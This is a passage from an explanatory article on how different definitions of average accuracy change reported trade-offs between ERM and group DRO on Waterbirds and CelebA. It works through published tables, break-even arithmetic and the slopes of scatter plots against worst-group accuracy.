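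The mixture matters more because Ye and colleagues measure robustness by the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. ERM's gap is 24.7 points in their table and 15.0 points in the table of Park and colleagues, who also aim to reduce this gap. The worst-group accuracies are fairly similar, at 72.6% and 69.1%, so most of the difference between the gaps comes from the averages.

Park and colleagues take results from three papers. Their figures for ERM, group DRO and two other methods come from Yang and colleagues, so they are plain averages. Their figures for progressive data expansion, which starts with a balanced subset of the training data and gradually adds to it, come from the paper that introduced the method. Their figures for ElRep come from a third paper. Park and colleagues do not state whether the three papers use the same average.

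Some comparisons in such a table are still safe. Any weighted average of the group accuracies is at least as high as the worst-group accuracy, which is 90.3% for progressive data expansion. Its plain average therefore beats ERM's 84.1% by at least 6 points, whichever average its reported 92.4% is. The order of the strongest methods is less certain. Progressive data expansion has 92.4%, ElRep 92.9% and the new method of Park and colleagues 92.1%. These figures are within a point of each other, and a difference in definition could easily change an average by more than that.

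A paper's stated definition of average accuracy may not apply to every average it reports. Jo and colleagues define their average as training-weighted for all their datasets, including Colored MNIST, where the classifier must tell low digits from high ones and colour is the misleading cue. They report an ERM average of 12.9% on this dataset. With two classes, a model that scored 12.9% on the training mix would score 87.1% if every answer were reversed, and ordinary training would not produce such a model. The 12.9% is almost certainly a plain average over a test set in which colour usually indicates the wrong class.

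### "Adjusted" and "unbiased" accuracy

Yang and colleagues call the group-balanced average "adjusted accuracy", which is confusing because the name would suit the training-weighted average equally well. Both adjust for the mix of groups in the test set, but on Waterbirds the training-weighted average gives the minority groups less weight than the plain average does, while the group-balanced average gives waterbirds more.

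For Classifier A, the invented model from the previous section, "adjusted accuracy" could therefore mean either 97.4% or 84.9%. An ERM result again helps to show which average a paper reports. If an ERM model has a worst-group accuracy of 65%, its group-balanced average cannot exceed 91.25%, so an "adjusted accuracy" of 97% must be training-weighted.

The term "unbiased accuracy" comes from research on debiasing. Learning from Failure, for example, trains one network to rely on the misleading cue and uses that network's mistakes to train a second one that relies on the cue less. In this literature, "biased" data usually means that the attribute predicts the label.

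*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea with a simple mathematical model. The label takes one of two values with equal probability, and the attribute matches the label with probability ρ. If ρ is above 0.5, the sample is biased. If ρ is exactly 0.5, the attribute carries no information about the label, and the paper treats this case as the true distribution of the data.

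When the labels are equally common and ρ = 0.5, each of the four groups makes up a quarter of the data, so accuracy on this model's unbiased distribution is the group-balanced average. But authors could use "unbiased" more loosely, for any data in which the attribute does not predict the label. The Waterbirds test set meets that condition, even though it has far more landbirds than waterbirds, so its plain average would also count as unbiased. Classifier A scores 84.9% under the first definition and 87.6% under the second.

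On CelebA, the plain and class-balanced averages both keep the link between hair colour and gender, so neither is unbiased in either sense. An "unbiased accuracy" therefore requires reweighting or resampling the groups, and authors should specify how they did it.

### Errors in descriptions of the groups

Anyone who recomputes an average from published group accuracies also needs the right group sizes, which papers sometimes describe incorrectly. Garg and colleagues and *SAGE* both wrongly describe the Waterbirds test set as balanced across groups.

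Ye and colleagues describe blond women as the majority group in CelebA's training set. Most blond people in it are women, but the largest group is non-blond women. The paper also describes worst-group accuracy as accuracy on images whose attribute usually goes with the other class, which would be an average over the minority groups. But its formula correctly takes the lowest group accuracy.

Matching counts to the wrong groups can do more damage. Liu and colleagues and Garg and colleagues both report the same training counts as the original dataset, but they list them in opposite orders. Liu and colleagues start with waterbirds on water, and Garg and colleagues start with landbirds on land. Someone who copied the counts from one paper and the group order from the other would give each group the wrong weight. Waterbirds on water, for example, would get the weight of landbirds on land.

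A table could also have the words "landbird" and "waterbird" swapped while the backgrounds stay correct. The next table shows how both mistakes affect Classifier A's training-weighted average.

| Group | Accuracy of A | Correct weight | Weight with the order reversed | Weight with the bird names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.5% | 73.0% | 22.0% | 1.2% |
| Landbirds on water | 80% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 22.0% |
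| Waterbirds on land | 65% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 95% | 22.0% | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| **Average** | | **97.4%** | **94.7%** | **69.9%** |

Swapping the bird names lowers the average by 27.5 points, because the two minority groups get 95% of the weight. Most researchers would notice such a low value for ERM. Reversing the order lowers the average by only 2.7 points, because the common groups keep 95% of the weight and exchange their shares. A drop that small could be mistaken for a real difference between two models.

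Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in the training, validation and test sets, so a table in which waterbirds are the larger class has its labels swapped.

Images can be in the wrong group even when the group counts are correct. Jo and colleagues confirm the labelling error that *MaskTune* found and count three landbird species labelled as waterbirds. That count matches the three species whose names happen to contain "tern". With corrected labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rises from 90.6% to 94.1% and its average from 92.7% to 94.7%. Results on the original and corrected versions of Waterbirds are therefore not directly comparable, even when papers use the same average.

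## Does the choice of average decide whether robust training seems to cost accuracy?

On both datasets, the choice of average decides whether robust training seems to lower accuracy. On Waterbirds, group DRO scores 3.5 points below ERM on the training-weighted average but at least 2 points above it on the group-balanced average. On CelebA, group DRO scores about 2 points below ERM on the training-weighted and plain averages but at least 6 points above it on the group-balanced average. Readers can check these differences from the accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues published, without needing the models.

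### The published trade-off

The table gives the accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues measured after their full search over settings, in percent, with binomial standard deviations in parentheses.

| Method | Waterbirds average | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA average | CelebA worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0 (0.2) | 63.7 (1.9) | 94.9 (0.2) | 47.8 (3.7) |
| Upweighting | 95.1 (0.3) | 88.0 (1.3) | 92.9 (0.2) | 83.3 (2.8) |
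| Group DRO | 93.5 (0.3) | 91.4 (1.1) | 92.9 (0.2) | 88.9 (2.3) |

Both datasets seem to show a trade-off. On Waterbirds, group DRO lowers average accuracy by 3.5 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 27.7 points. On CelebA, it lowers average accuracy by 2.0 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 41.1 points. The paper summarizes this by saying that group DRO improves worst-group accuracy "at a small cost in average accuracy".

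The standard deviations also indicate which group is the worst. For ERM on Waterbirds, the standard deviation of 1.9 points fits the 642 test images in each waterbird group, whereas the 2,255 in each landbird group would give 1.0. Of the two waterbird groups, the worst must be waterbirds on land, because an accuracy of 63.7% for waterbirds on water would lower the training-weighted average by 8 points, and the reported average is only 3 points below 100%. On CelebA, the standard deviations for all three methods fit the group of blond men, which has 180 test images.

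### Why the group-balanced average reverses the order

Worst-group accuracy alone puts limits on the group-balanced average. ERM does best if it makes no mistakes in the other three groups:

highest possible group-balanced average for ERM on Waterbirds = (63.7 + 300) / 4 = 90.9%

On Waterbirds, group DRO's average over groups is lowest if every group is only as accurate as the worst one, which gives 91.4%. Group DRO is ahead of ERM even then. On CelebA, ERM's average is at most (47.8 + 300) / 4, or 87.0%, which assumes 100% accuracy on the other three groups, while group DRO's is at least 88.9%.

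The same argument works for any two models. A robust model must have the higher group-balanced average if its worst-group accuracy is above 75 + w/4, where w is the ERM model's worst-group accuracy in percent. Sagawa and colleagues also compared ERM and group DRO with a strong penalty on the network's parameters and with training stopped after one pass through the data. Group DRO meets this condition in all of these comparisons.

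| Dataset and setting | Reported average, ERM | Reported average, group DRO | Highest possible group-balanced average, ERM | Lowest possible group-balanced average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, after the search | 97.0% | 93.5% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, one pass | 93.8% | 93.2% | 76.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, after the search | 94.9% | 92.9% | 87.0% | 88.9% |
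| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 84.5% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, one pass | 94.6% | 91.8% | 81.3% | 88.3% |

### How sampling error affects the Waterbirds margin

The limits are exact for the images in the test set, but the margin on Waterbirds after the search is only 0.5 points, which is weak evidence that group DRO would also be ahead on new images. If both models were exactly at their limits and their errors were independent, the difference between their group-balanced averages would have a standard error of about 0.65 points, which is larger than the margin.

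The reported averages make the limits tighter. ERM's training-weighted average is 3.0 points below 100%. Waterbirds on land account for 0.4 of these points, since they have 1.2% of the weight and an error rate of 36.3%, and the other groups account for the remaining 2.6. Those remaining errors lower the group-balanced average least if they are all among landbirds on land, the group with the largest training weight, where they amount to an error rate of 3.5%. ERM's group-balanced average is therefore at most 90.0%.

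Group DRO's average is 2.1 points above its worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, so at least one group must do better than 91.4%. The group-balanced average again rises least if only landbirds on land do better, and their accuracy would then have to be 94.3%. Group DRO's group-balanced average is therefore at least 92.1%. The margin is now about 2 points, or three standard errors.

On CelebA, the same calculation puts ERM at 84.6% at most and group DRO at 90.9% at least. That gap of about 6 points is more than five standard errors.

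The binomial formula does not cover differences between training runs, but the Waterbirds accuracies that Jo and colleagues list provide a check. ERM has 97.3% average and 62.6% worst-group accuracy, and group DRO has 92.7% and 90.6%. Worst-group accuracy alone no longer settles the order, because the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies could be as high as 90.7% for ERM and as low as 90.6% for group DRO. With the listed averages included, that mean is at most 90.2% for ERM and at least 91.3% for group DRO, so the reversal holds here too.

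### What the same numbers say about the other averages

On Waterbirds, it is harder to tell whether ERM or group DRO has the higher plain average. Based on worst-group accuracy alone, the plain average could be as high as 96.0% for ERM and as low as 91.4% for group DRO. The reported averages narrow the ranges to 81.2–94.7% for ERM and 92.5–96.6% for group DRO, which still overlap.

ERM could have a higher plain average than group DRO only if it classified at least 94% of landbirds on water correctly, because that group has 38.9% of the weight. This is possible, but the published plain averages for ERM are below 92.5%, the minimum for group DRO. Yang and colleagues report 84.1%, and Liu and colleagues report 90.7%, which is probably also a plain average. Group DRO therefore probably has the higher plain average, though the numbers from Sagawa and colleagues are not enough to prove it.

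On CelebA, the published averages are almost certainly plain averages, so the plain average shows a loss in accuracy. The class-balanced average could show a loss or a gain, since ERM's could be anywhere from 80.9% to 95.6% and group DRO's anywhere from 91.2% to 95.6%.

| Average | Higher on Waterbirds | Higher on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Training-weighted | ERM, by 3.5 points | ERM, by about 2 points |
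| Plain test | Probably group DRO | ERM, by 2.0 points |
| Class-balanced | Group DRO, by at least 2 points | Not determined |
| Group-balanced | Group DRO, by at least 2 points | Group DRO, by at least 6 points |

### Break-even rates

Robust training usually raises accuracy on some groups and lowers it on others. Suppose that it costs one point on groups with a total weight of W. The average stays the same if the remaining groups gain:

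break-even gain = W / (1 − W) points

When the Waterbirds average is weighted by training-set group sizes, the two common groups get 95% of the weight, so losing one point of accuracy on them cancels out a gain of about 19 points on the minority groups. The plain average gives the common and minority groups equal weight, so a one-point gain on the minority groups is enough to offset a one-point loss on the common groups.

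The rates are higher if only the worst group improves and all three others lose a point.

| Groups that improve | Training-weighted | Plain test | Class-balanced | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: both minority groups | 19 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land only | 85 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| CelebA: blond men only | 116 | 110 | 29 | 3 |

A break-even gain above 100 points is impossible. On CelebA, raising accuracy on blond men from 0% to 100% would add only 0.9 points to the plain average. ERM already classifies 47.8% of them correctly, so raising that to 100% would offset a loss of less than half a point on everyone else.

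Gains in the training-weighted average on Waterbirds have a similar limit. Neither minority group has an error rate above 36.3% under ERM, so removing all errors in both would add at most 1.8 points. Any method that lowers accuracy on the common groups by 2 points must therefore have a lower training-weighted average than ERM, however much it helps the minority groups.

### A second worked example

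Classifier B is a hypothetical robust model, with group accuracies chosen so that its training-weighted average and worst-group accuracy are close to those of group DRO. The table compares it with Classifier A, the hypothetical ERM-like model from earlier. The last three columns show how many percentage points each group contributes to the change in the average.

| Group | A | B | Training-weighted | Plain test | Group-balanced |
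|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.5% | 94% | −4.01 | −2.14 | −1.38 |
| Landbirds on water | 80% | 92% | +0.46 | +4.67 | +3.00 |
| Waterbirds on land | 65% | 91% | +0.30 | +2.88 | +6.50 |
| Waterbirds on water | 95% | 94% | −0.22 | −0.11 | −0.25 |
| **Change from A to B** | | | **−3.5** | **+5.3** | **+7.9** |

With training weights, B loses an average of 4.5 points on the common groups and gains an average of 15.3 on the minority groups, or 3.4 points gained for each point lost. That ratio is far below the 19 needed for the training-weighted average to break even, but well above the 1 needed for the plain average.

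A's average accuracy ranges from 84.9% to 97.4% depending on the definition, while B's stays between 92.7% and 93.9% because B does about equally well on every group. So when a table compares ERM with a robust method, the definition of average accuracy mostly affects the ERM row.

### Robust training with little or no loss

The training-weighted average makes robust training more likely to show a drop in average accuracy, but the drop does not always appear. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO has higher average accuracy than ERM (96.6% against 95.7%) and higher worst-group accuracy (84.6% against 21.3%), partly because the strong penalty hurts ERM. But even compared with the best ERM model from the full search, this version of group DRO is only 0.4 points lower in average accuracy and is 20.9 points higher in worst-group accuracy.

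Most of the 3.5-point drop occurs when Sagawa and colleagues try to raise worst-group accuracy further. They add C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the number of training images in the group and C is a tuned constant, because small groups tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. This gives small groups more weight in training. Worst-group accuracy rises from 84.6% to 90.5%, and the training-weighted average falls from 96.6% to 93.7%. We can't tell from the published numbers whether the group-balanced average rises or falls, because its possible ranges before and after this step overlap.

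The drop in average accuracy also depends on the training method. Jo and colleagues list a version of deep feature reweighting (DFR) with an average of 97.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% on Waterbirds. If that average follows their stated definition, it is 0.3 points below ERM's, while group DRO's average is 4.6 points below ERM's, with almost the same worst-group accuracy as DFR. On CelebA, DFR has the larger drop, 4.3 points compared with 2.3 for group DRO, and also the lower worst-group accuracy.

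### The claim that average accuracy barely changes

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that average accuracy is "nearly identical across class-balancing methods". They compare ordinary training with three ways of balancing the classes: discarding images from the larger class, drawing images from the smaller class more often, and giving the smaller class more weight in the loss. They test these methods when training the whole network and when retraining its last layer on held-out images. In one chart, however, discarding images lowers average accuracy, which they attribute to the lack of data.

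Hill and colleagues do not define their average, but it is probably the plain one. They use the same software library, Milkshake, as LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, and two people worked on both papers. The earlier paper gives these averages:

| Method | Waterbirds average | CelebA average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.2% | 94.4% |
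| Last-layer retraining with balanced classes | 94.8% | 93.6% |
| SELF, which retrains on images where two versions of the network disagree | 94.0% | 91.7% |
| DFR, which retrains with balanced groups | 94.9% | 92.6% |

The plain average fits the results on both datasets. If the 90.2% on Waterbirds were training-weighted, ERM would have to misclassify about 9% of the birds on their usual background, which is implausibly high. The CelebA result rules out the group-balanced average, because the highest worst-group accuracy that LaBonte and colleagues report for any ERM model on CelebA is 67.2%. That would limit the group-balanced average to 91.8%, but the reported figure is 94.4%.

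The table therefore compares each robust method's plain average with ERM's. All three methods raise it on Waterbirds, by 3.8 to 4.7 points, and lower it on CelebA, by 0.8 to 2.7 points. The caption describes DFR as having a slight trade-off compared with ERM, but of these two datasets, that is true only of CelebA.

With training weights, the gain on Waterbirds would probably disappear. Class-balanced retraining has a worst-group accuracy of 92.6% and a plain average of 94.8%, so its training-weighted average is at most 96.8%. An ERM model that got 98% of birds on their usual background right, and at least 72.4% of the others, would have a training-weighted average of at least 96.7%. LaBonte and colleagues measured 72.4% as ERM's worst-group accuracy on the training set.

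Better data also explains part of the gain. LaBonte and colleagues retrained on half of the Waterbirds validation set. That half contains about 300 birds on unusual backgrounds, compared with 240 in the whole training set. Simply adding these images to ERM's training data raised its worst-group accuracy from 72.4% to 81.6%. Hill and colleagues avoid this advantage by holding out a fifth of the training set instead.

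Their finding that average accuracy is stable is less informative than it seems. On CelebA, balancing the classes raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 44.1% to 66.3% in the earlier experiments, but an improvement of that size on blond men adds only 0.2 points to the plain average. On Waterbirds, class balancing hardly changed worst-group accuracy (72.4% and 72.6%), so there was little reason to expect the average to change.

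Hill and colleagues also varied the size of the minority groups in the held-out set, from 5% of the majority groups' size to equal size. They again describe average accuracy as "remarkably stable", even where worst-group accuracy changes substantially. How to interpret this on Waterbirds depends on which average they used. If both minority groups gain 10 points, the training-weighted average rises by only 0.5 points, which would be hard to see on a chart. The plain average rises by 5 points unless the majority groups get worse. A stable plain average would therefore mean either that the majority groups lost about as much as the minority groups gained, or that the gain was mostly limited to waterbirds on land, which have 11.1% of the weight in that average.

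### When the loss is real

One argument for the training-weighted average is that the accuracy loss it shows is real wherever the model will be used on images like those in the training set. On 1,000 new images with the Waterbirds training mix, a model trained with ERM would make about 30 mistakes and one trained with group DRO about 65.

Group DRO's extra mistakes are on birds shown on their usual background. From the published numbers, the error rate on these birds must be between 1.2% and 2.7% for ERM and between 6.4% and 6.8% for group DRO, which is more than twice as high. Using the plain or balanced average does not remove these mistakes. It only gives more weight to the improvement on the other birds.

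How much this matters depends on the mix of images the model will be used on. Jo and colleagues note that research on spurious correlations usually assumes the group proportions at test time are not reliably known, and therefore evaluates worst-group accuracy. If the proportions are likely to stay close to those in training, their framework allows a narrower range of possible mixes, and the training-weighted average is then a good guide.

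Classifier B overtakes classifier A in average accuracy once about 23% of birds appear on an unusual background, if the proportions of landbirds and waterbirds within the common and minority groups stay as they are in training. The share of birds on an unusual background is 5% in the training set and 50% in the test set. The builders of Waterbirds chose both figures, so neither is evidence of how often real birds appear on unusual backgrounds.

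The reply is stronger for CelebA, whose mix of groups comes from real photographs and is nearly the same in training and testing. On the official test set, group DRO classifies 74 more blond men correctly than ERM does, but about 470 fewer of the other images. The group-balanced average still favours group DRO because it gives blond men extra weight. That weighting is reasonable if the aim is to serve each group equally well, but the resulting average does not estimate how many mistakes the model would make on a similar collection of photographs.

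## How does the average change the slope of scatter plots against worst-group accuracy?

Researchers often plot each model as a point, with average accuracy on the horizontal axis and worst-group accuracy on the vertical axis. On Waterbirds, the same models can form a downward slope with the training-weighted average and an upward slope with the plain or balanced averages. Part of any slope is arithmetic, because the average includes the worst group's accuracy. The rest depends on how the other groups' accuracies vary from model to model.

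### Accuracy on the line

Interest in these plots grew out of a pattern called "accuracy on the line". In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on data from one distribution. They then plotted each model's accuracy on that distribution (in-distribution accuracy) and on a different one (out-of-distribution accuracy). In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, so the first accuracy predicted the second.

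One test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2, a test set that other researchers later collected in nearly the same way. Across 1,060 models, a straight line explained 99.7% of the variation. Nearest-neighbour methods and logistic regression fell on the same line as deep networks. Training for longer, or on more data from the same distribution, moved a model along the line.

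The lines are straightest after a probit transformation of both axes. This converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. It stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors.

The pattern has exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital.

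Miller and colleagues also give a mathematical model that produces such lines. In it, each class is a round cloud of points, and the shift rescales the clouds and moves them partly in a random direction. Linear classifiers that are independent of that direction then fall close to a straight line on probit axes. Waterbirds does not fit this condition well because its worst group differs from most training images in its background, the feature that helps a classifier fit the training data.

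### What the horizontal axis has to measure

A scatter plot that tests for accuracy on the line must show in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis. On Waterbirds, the training-weighted average estimates in-distribution accuracy, but the plain average does not.

A plot of worst-group accuracy against the plain Waterbirds average therefore compares two measures of performance on the same shifted test set. A linear trend in that plot would not show that accuracy on the training distribution predicts worst-group accuracy. The same is true of plots that use a balanced average. On CelebA, the plain average is a good substitute for the training-weighted one because the two are almost equal.

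Even with the right average, Waterbirds plots differ from those of Miller and colleagues, whose two accuracies come from separate test sets. On Waterbirds, the worst group's test images count towards both axes, so a model that gets more of them right moves up and, unless it does worse on the other groups, to the right.

### The built-in part of the correlation

Let W be a model's worst-group accuracy, R its average accuracy on the other groups, and w the weight of the worst group. The model's average accuracy A is then:

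A = wW + (1 − w)R

Variance measures how widely a quantity varies between models. It is the average squared difference between each model's value and the mean. Covariance measures whether two quantities vary together. It is the average product of each model's differences from the two means, and it is positive if models above the mean on one quantity tend to be above the mean on the other.

If the same group is worst for every model, the formula for A gives:

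covariance of A and W = w × (variance of W) + (1 − w) × (covariance of R and W)

The first term is built in, because it is positive whenever worst-group accuracy varies, even if accuracy on the other groups is unrelated to it. The second term depends on how the models behave.

The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of A and W divided by the variance of A. A variance cannot be negative, so the slope has the same sign as the covariance. The slope is negative when the second term of the covariance is negative and larger in magnitude than the first, which happens when the other groups lose more than w / (1 − w) points, on average, for each point that the worst group gains. This threshold is the inverse of the break-even gain in the previous section.

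| Average | Weight of the worst group | Loss elsewhere that makes the slope zero | Slope if only the worst group varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds (waterbirds on land)** | | | |
| Training-weighted | 1.2% | 0.012 points | 86 |
| Plain test | 11.1% | 0.12 points | 9 |
| Class-balanced and group-balanced | 25% | 0.33 points | 4 |
| **CelebA (blond men)** | | | |
| Training-weighted | 0.9% | 0.009 points | 117 |
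| Plain test | 0.9% | 0.009 points | 111 |
| Class-balanced | 3.4% | 0.035 points | 30 |
| Group-balanced | 25% | 0.33 points | 4 |

The last column shows why a steep slope is not evidence of a strong relationship. If only the worst group's accuracy varies, the line is steepest for the average that gives this group the least weight, because that average hardly changes.

The worst group's own contribution to the average can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose that, across a set of Waterbirds models, worst-group accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of the other groups has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the two are unrelated. The correlation between average and worst-group accuracy would be 0.12 with training weights, 0.78 with the plain average and 0.96 with a balanced average. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight line, so the plot with the balanced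 average would look like a strong finding.

The second term is also partly arithmetic, because the other groups can never be less accurate than the worst one. A model with a worst-group accuracy of 90% has a group-balanced average between 90% and 97.5%, while a model with a worst-group accuracy of 50% has one between 50% and 87.5%. These ranges do not overlap, so the first model must have the higher average. With training weights, the second model's average could be as high as 99.4%, so either model could have the higher average.

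The worst group can also differ between models, especially robust models, whose group accuracies are close together. If the worst group changes to landbirds on water, its weight in the plain average is 38.9% instead of 11.1%. The formula then no longer holds with a single value of w, and the plot can bend where the worst group changes.

### The slope between classifiers A and B

The two hypothetical classifiers from earlier show how the sign of the slope can change. Worst-group accuracy rises by 26 points from A to B, and the table splits the change in each average into its two parts.

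| Average | Change from A to B | Due to the worst group | Due to the other groups | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-weighted | −3.5 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −7.5 |
| Plain test | +5.3 | +2.9 | +2.4 | +4.9 |
| Balanced | +7.9 | +6.5 | +1.4 | +3.3 |

The slope is the change in worst-group accuracy for each point of change in average accuracy. The average includes the worst group, so a gain in that group contributes directly to the average. This contribution is too small to offset the losses on landbirds on land when groups are weighted by their share of the training data, but it accounts for more than four fifths of the increase in the average when groups are weighted equally.

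The other groups also contribute differently because the averages weight them differently. Changing the average therefore changes both terms of the covariance.

Published results give a similar slope. The training-weighted slope from ERM to group DRO on Waterbirds is −7.9 for the tuned models of Sagawa and colleagues and −6.1 for the figures Jo and colleagues list.

The training-weighted slope is not always negative. With a strong penalty on the network's parameters, group DRO beat ERM on both average and worst-group accuracy, with a slope of about +70. This is close to the slope of 86 that would result if only accuracy on waterbirds on land had changed. If this group is the worst for both models, it accounts for about 0.7 points of the 0.9-point rise in average accuracy.

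### Scatter plots of many ERM models

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) plots average against worst-group accuracy for 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA. All the models used ordinary training, but they varied in network architecture and in pretraining, which is earlier training on other images. The horizontal axis shows the training-weighted average, so it measures in-distribution accuracy.

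On their best-fitting lines, worst-group accuracy rises by 8.3 points for each point of average accuracy on Waterbirds and by 3.9 points on CelebA. The lines explain about 90% of the variation on both datasets (r² = 0.9).

The built-in share follows from these figures. Dividing r² by the slope gives cov(A, W)/var(W), the number of points the average rises, on the fitted trend, for each point of worst-group accuracy. The worst group itself contributes w points of this rise. The table assumes that the worst groups are waterbirds on land and blond men.

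| Dataset | Rise in average per point of worst-group accuracy | Due to the worst group | Due to the other groups | Built-in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.108 | 0.012 | 0.097 | 11% |
| CelebA | 0.231 | 0.009 | 0.222 | 4% |

Most of the upward trend therefore comes from the models themselves, because networks that did better on the worst group also tended to do better on the others. On Waterbirds, the better-classified groups must include birds on their usual background. Even if accuracy on landbirds on water improved as fast as accuracy on waterbirds on land, it would add only 0.038 points to the rise, leaving 0.058 points for the two common groups.

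The size of the slope still depends heavily on which average is used. If landbirds on water gain between half a point and one point for each point that waterbirds on land gain, the same models would have a slope of about 2 to 3 against the plain average. A reader who compared that with the published 8.3 might conclude that worst-group accuracy had become less sensitive to model quality, even though only the group weights in the average had changed.

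The upward slope of 8.3 and the downward slope of 7.9 between ERM and group DRO use the same average on the same dataset but compare different models. A better pretrained network can improve every group, whereas group DRO starts from the same network and trades accuracy on common groups for accuracy on rare ones. A scatter plot that mixes architectures with training methods combines both effects, so its slope depends partly on how many models of each kind it includes.

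Izmailov and colleagues do not consider the relationship between average and worst-group accuracy entirely linear on either dataset. On Waterbirds, many models have a worst-group accuracy of around 20%, and among them average accuracy is only weakly related to worst-group accuracy. The same is true on CelebA among the best models, whose worst-group accuracies are between 40% and 50%. The model with the highest worst-group accuracy, a ResNet-101 with 51%, has an average of 95.45%, while ConvNext XLarge, a larger network, has an average of 96.2%. The ResNet-101 is at least as accurate on its worst group, so its lower average must come from the other groups.

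### A plot without the built-in part

Izmailov and colleagues also plotted worst-group accuracy after deep feature reweighting (DFR) against the original ERM model's average accuracy, again training-weighted. DFR here retrains the last layer on group-balanced validation images, so the two axes come from different classifiers.

The original model's average accuracy does not include the retrained classifier's worst-group accuracy, so the formula for the average cannot itself produce a correlation between them. Yet the correlation is stronger than in the original plots, with a slope of 3.9 on Waterbirds and 4.6 on CelebA, and r² rounding to 1.0 on both. This is therefore better evidence than the original plots of a real link between in-distribution accuracy and robustness.

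Izmailov and colleagues conclude that models with higher in-distribution accuracy generally learn better representations of the object. But on Waterbirds, much of that learning may happen during pretraining. A standard ResNet-50 with only its last layer trained on Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 92.9% after full training followed by DFR. The line on Waterbirds may therefore mainly reflect the quality of pretraining. On CelebA, training on the dataset improved the result for every model.

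The link is also weaker on chest X-rays, where r² was only 0.2 after DFR. Izmailov and colleagues measured performance on this data by the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy.

### Correlations across the SubpopBench models

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models for SubpopBench, covering 20 training methods and 12 datasets, and compared worst-group accuracy with their other measures on representative datasets. They sort the measures into three sets:

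- Group-balanced and class-balanced accuracy rise with worst-group accuracy.
- Worst-class precision and expected calibration error fall as worst-group accuracy rises. Precision is the share of images given a label that really belong to that class, and calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its actual accuracy.
- The remaining measures show no consistent relationship across datasets.

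The plain average appears to belong with the remaining measures. Yang and colleagues describe their comparison as complete, and the only measures they name as rising with worst-group accuracy are the two balanced accuracies. The only ones they name as falling are precision and calibration error.

This fits the published results for robust training, which tends to raise the plain average on Waterbirds and lower it on CelebA. So if the slope's sign differs between datasets, the cause may be differences in their test sets as much as in how models behave.

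The correlations Yang and colleagues report for group-balanced accuracy on five datasets also fit the arithmetic. The built-in weight in the table is 1 divided by the number of groups, where each combination of class and attribute is a group.

| Dataset | Task | Groups | Built-in weight | Correlation with worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMICNotes | Predicting death from hospital notes | 4 | 25% | 0.99 |
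| CelebA | Recognising blond hair | 4 | 25% | 0.98 |
| CheXpert | Finding disease in chest X-rays | 12 | 8.3% | 0.91 |
| CivilComments | Recognising toxic comments | 16 | 6.3% | 0.82 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Finding disease in chest X-rays | 12 | 8.3% | 0.28 |

The two datasets with only four groups have the highest correlations. MIMIC-CXR has the lowest. Its models span roughly 8 points in worst-group accuracy, compared with 30 to 50 on the other datasets, so the built-in term varies little. Five datasets are too few to separate the effects of group count and accuracy spread from real differences between the models.

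In the CelebA plot, group-balanced accuracy ranges from about 82% to 92% and worst-group accuracy from about 50% to 90%. The correlation is 0.98, so the slope must be roughly 4, as it would be if only accuracy on blond men varied. The near-perfect line is therefore weak evidence that models that do better on blond men also do better on the other groups.

The rise in class-balanced accuracy is more informative on CelebA, because blond men have little weight in that average. Blond women have almost half of the weight, so the rise likely occurs because models that recognise more blond men also recognise more blond women. This could also explain why worst-class precision has a correlation of −0.86 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA. A model that predicts "blond" more often finds more of the blond people but also mislabels more of the non-blond people, who outnumber them by more than six to one.

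Yang and colleagues see a trade-off because precision and their calibration measure both fall as worst-group accuracy rises. That makes sense for precision, but a lower calibration error is better. If they plotted the error itself, the negative correlation would mean that models with higher worst-group accuracy were also better calibrated.

They also cite Izmailov and colleagues as earlier support for the rise in group-balanced and class-balanced accuracy. But Izmailov and colleagues plotted the training-weighted average, and their linear fits on Waterbirds and CelebA were tightest for worst-group accuracy after DFR. Both sets of plots are called "accuracy on the line", but they have different horizontal axes, and the part of the slope that follows from how the average is defined is very different.

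### When the relationship is curved

*Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) trained 500 ERM models on each of six datasets, including Waterbirds, and found that the scatter plots followed curves instead of straight lines. It divided most datasets into a majority and a minority subpopulation by an attribute. Each subpopulation contains both classes, so on Waterbirds it is broader than a group, and the plots do not show worst-group accuracy.

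Liang and colleagues plot the accuracies on the two subpopulations against each other and call the resulting curve a "moon shape". Along part of the curve, models that do better on the majority do consistently worse on the minority, but beyond a turning point the two accuracies rise together.

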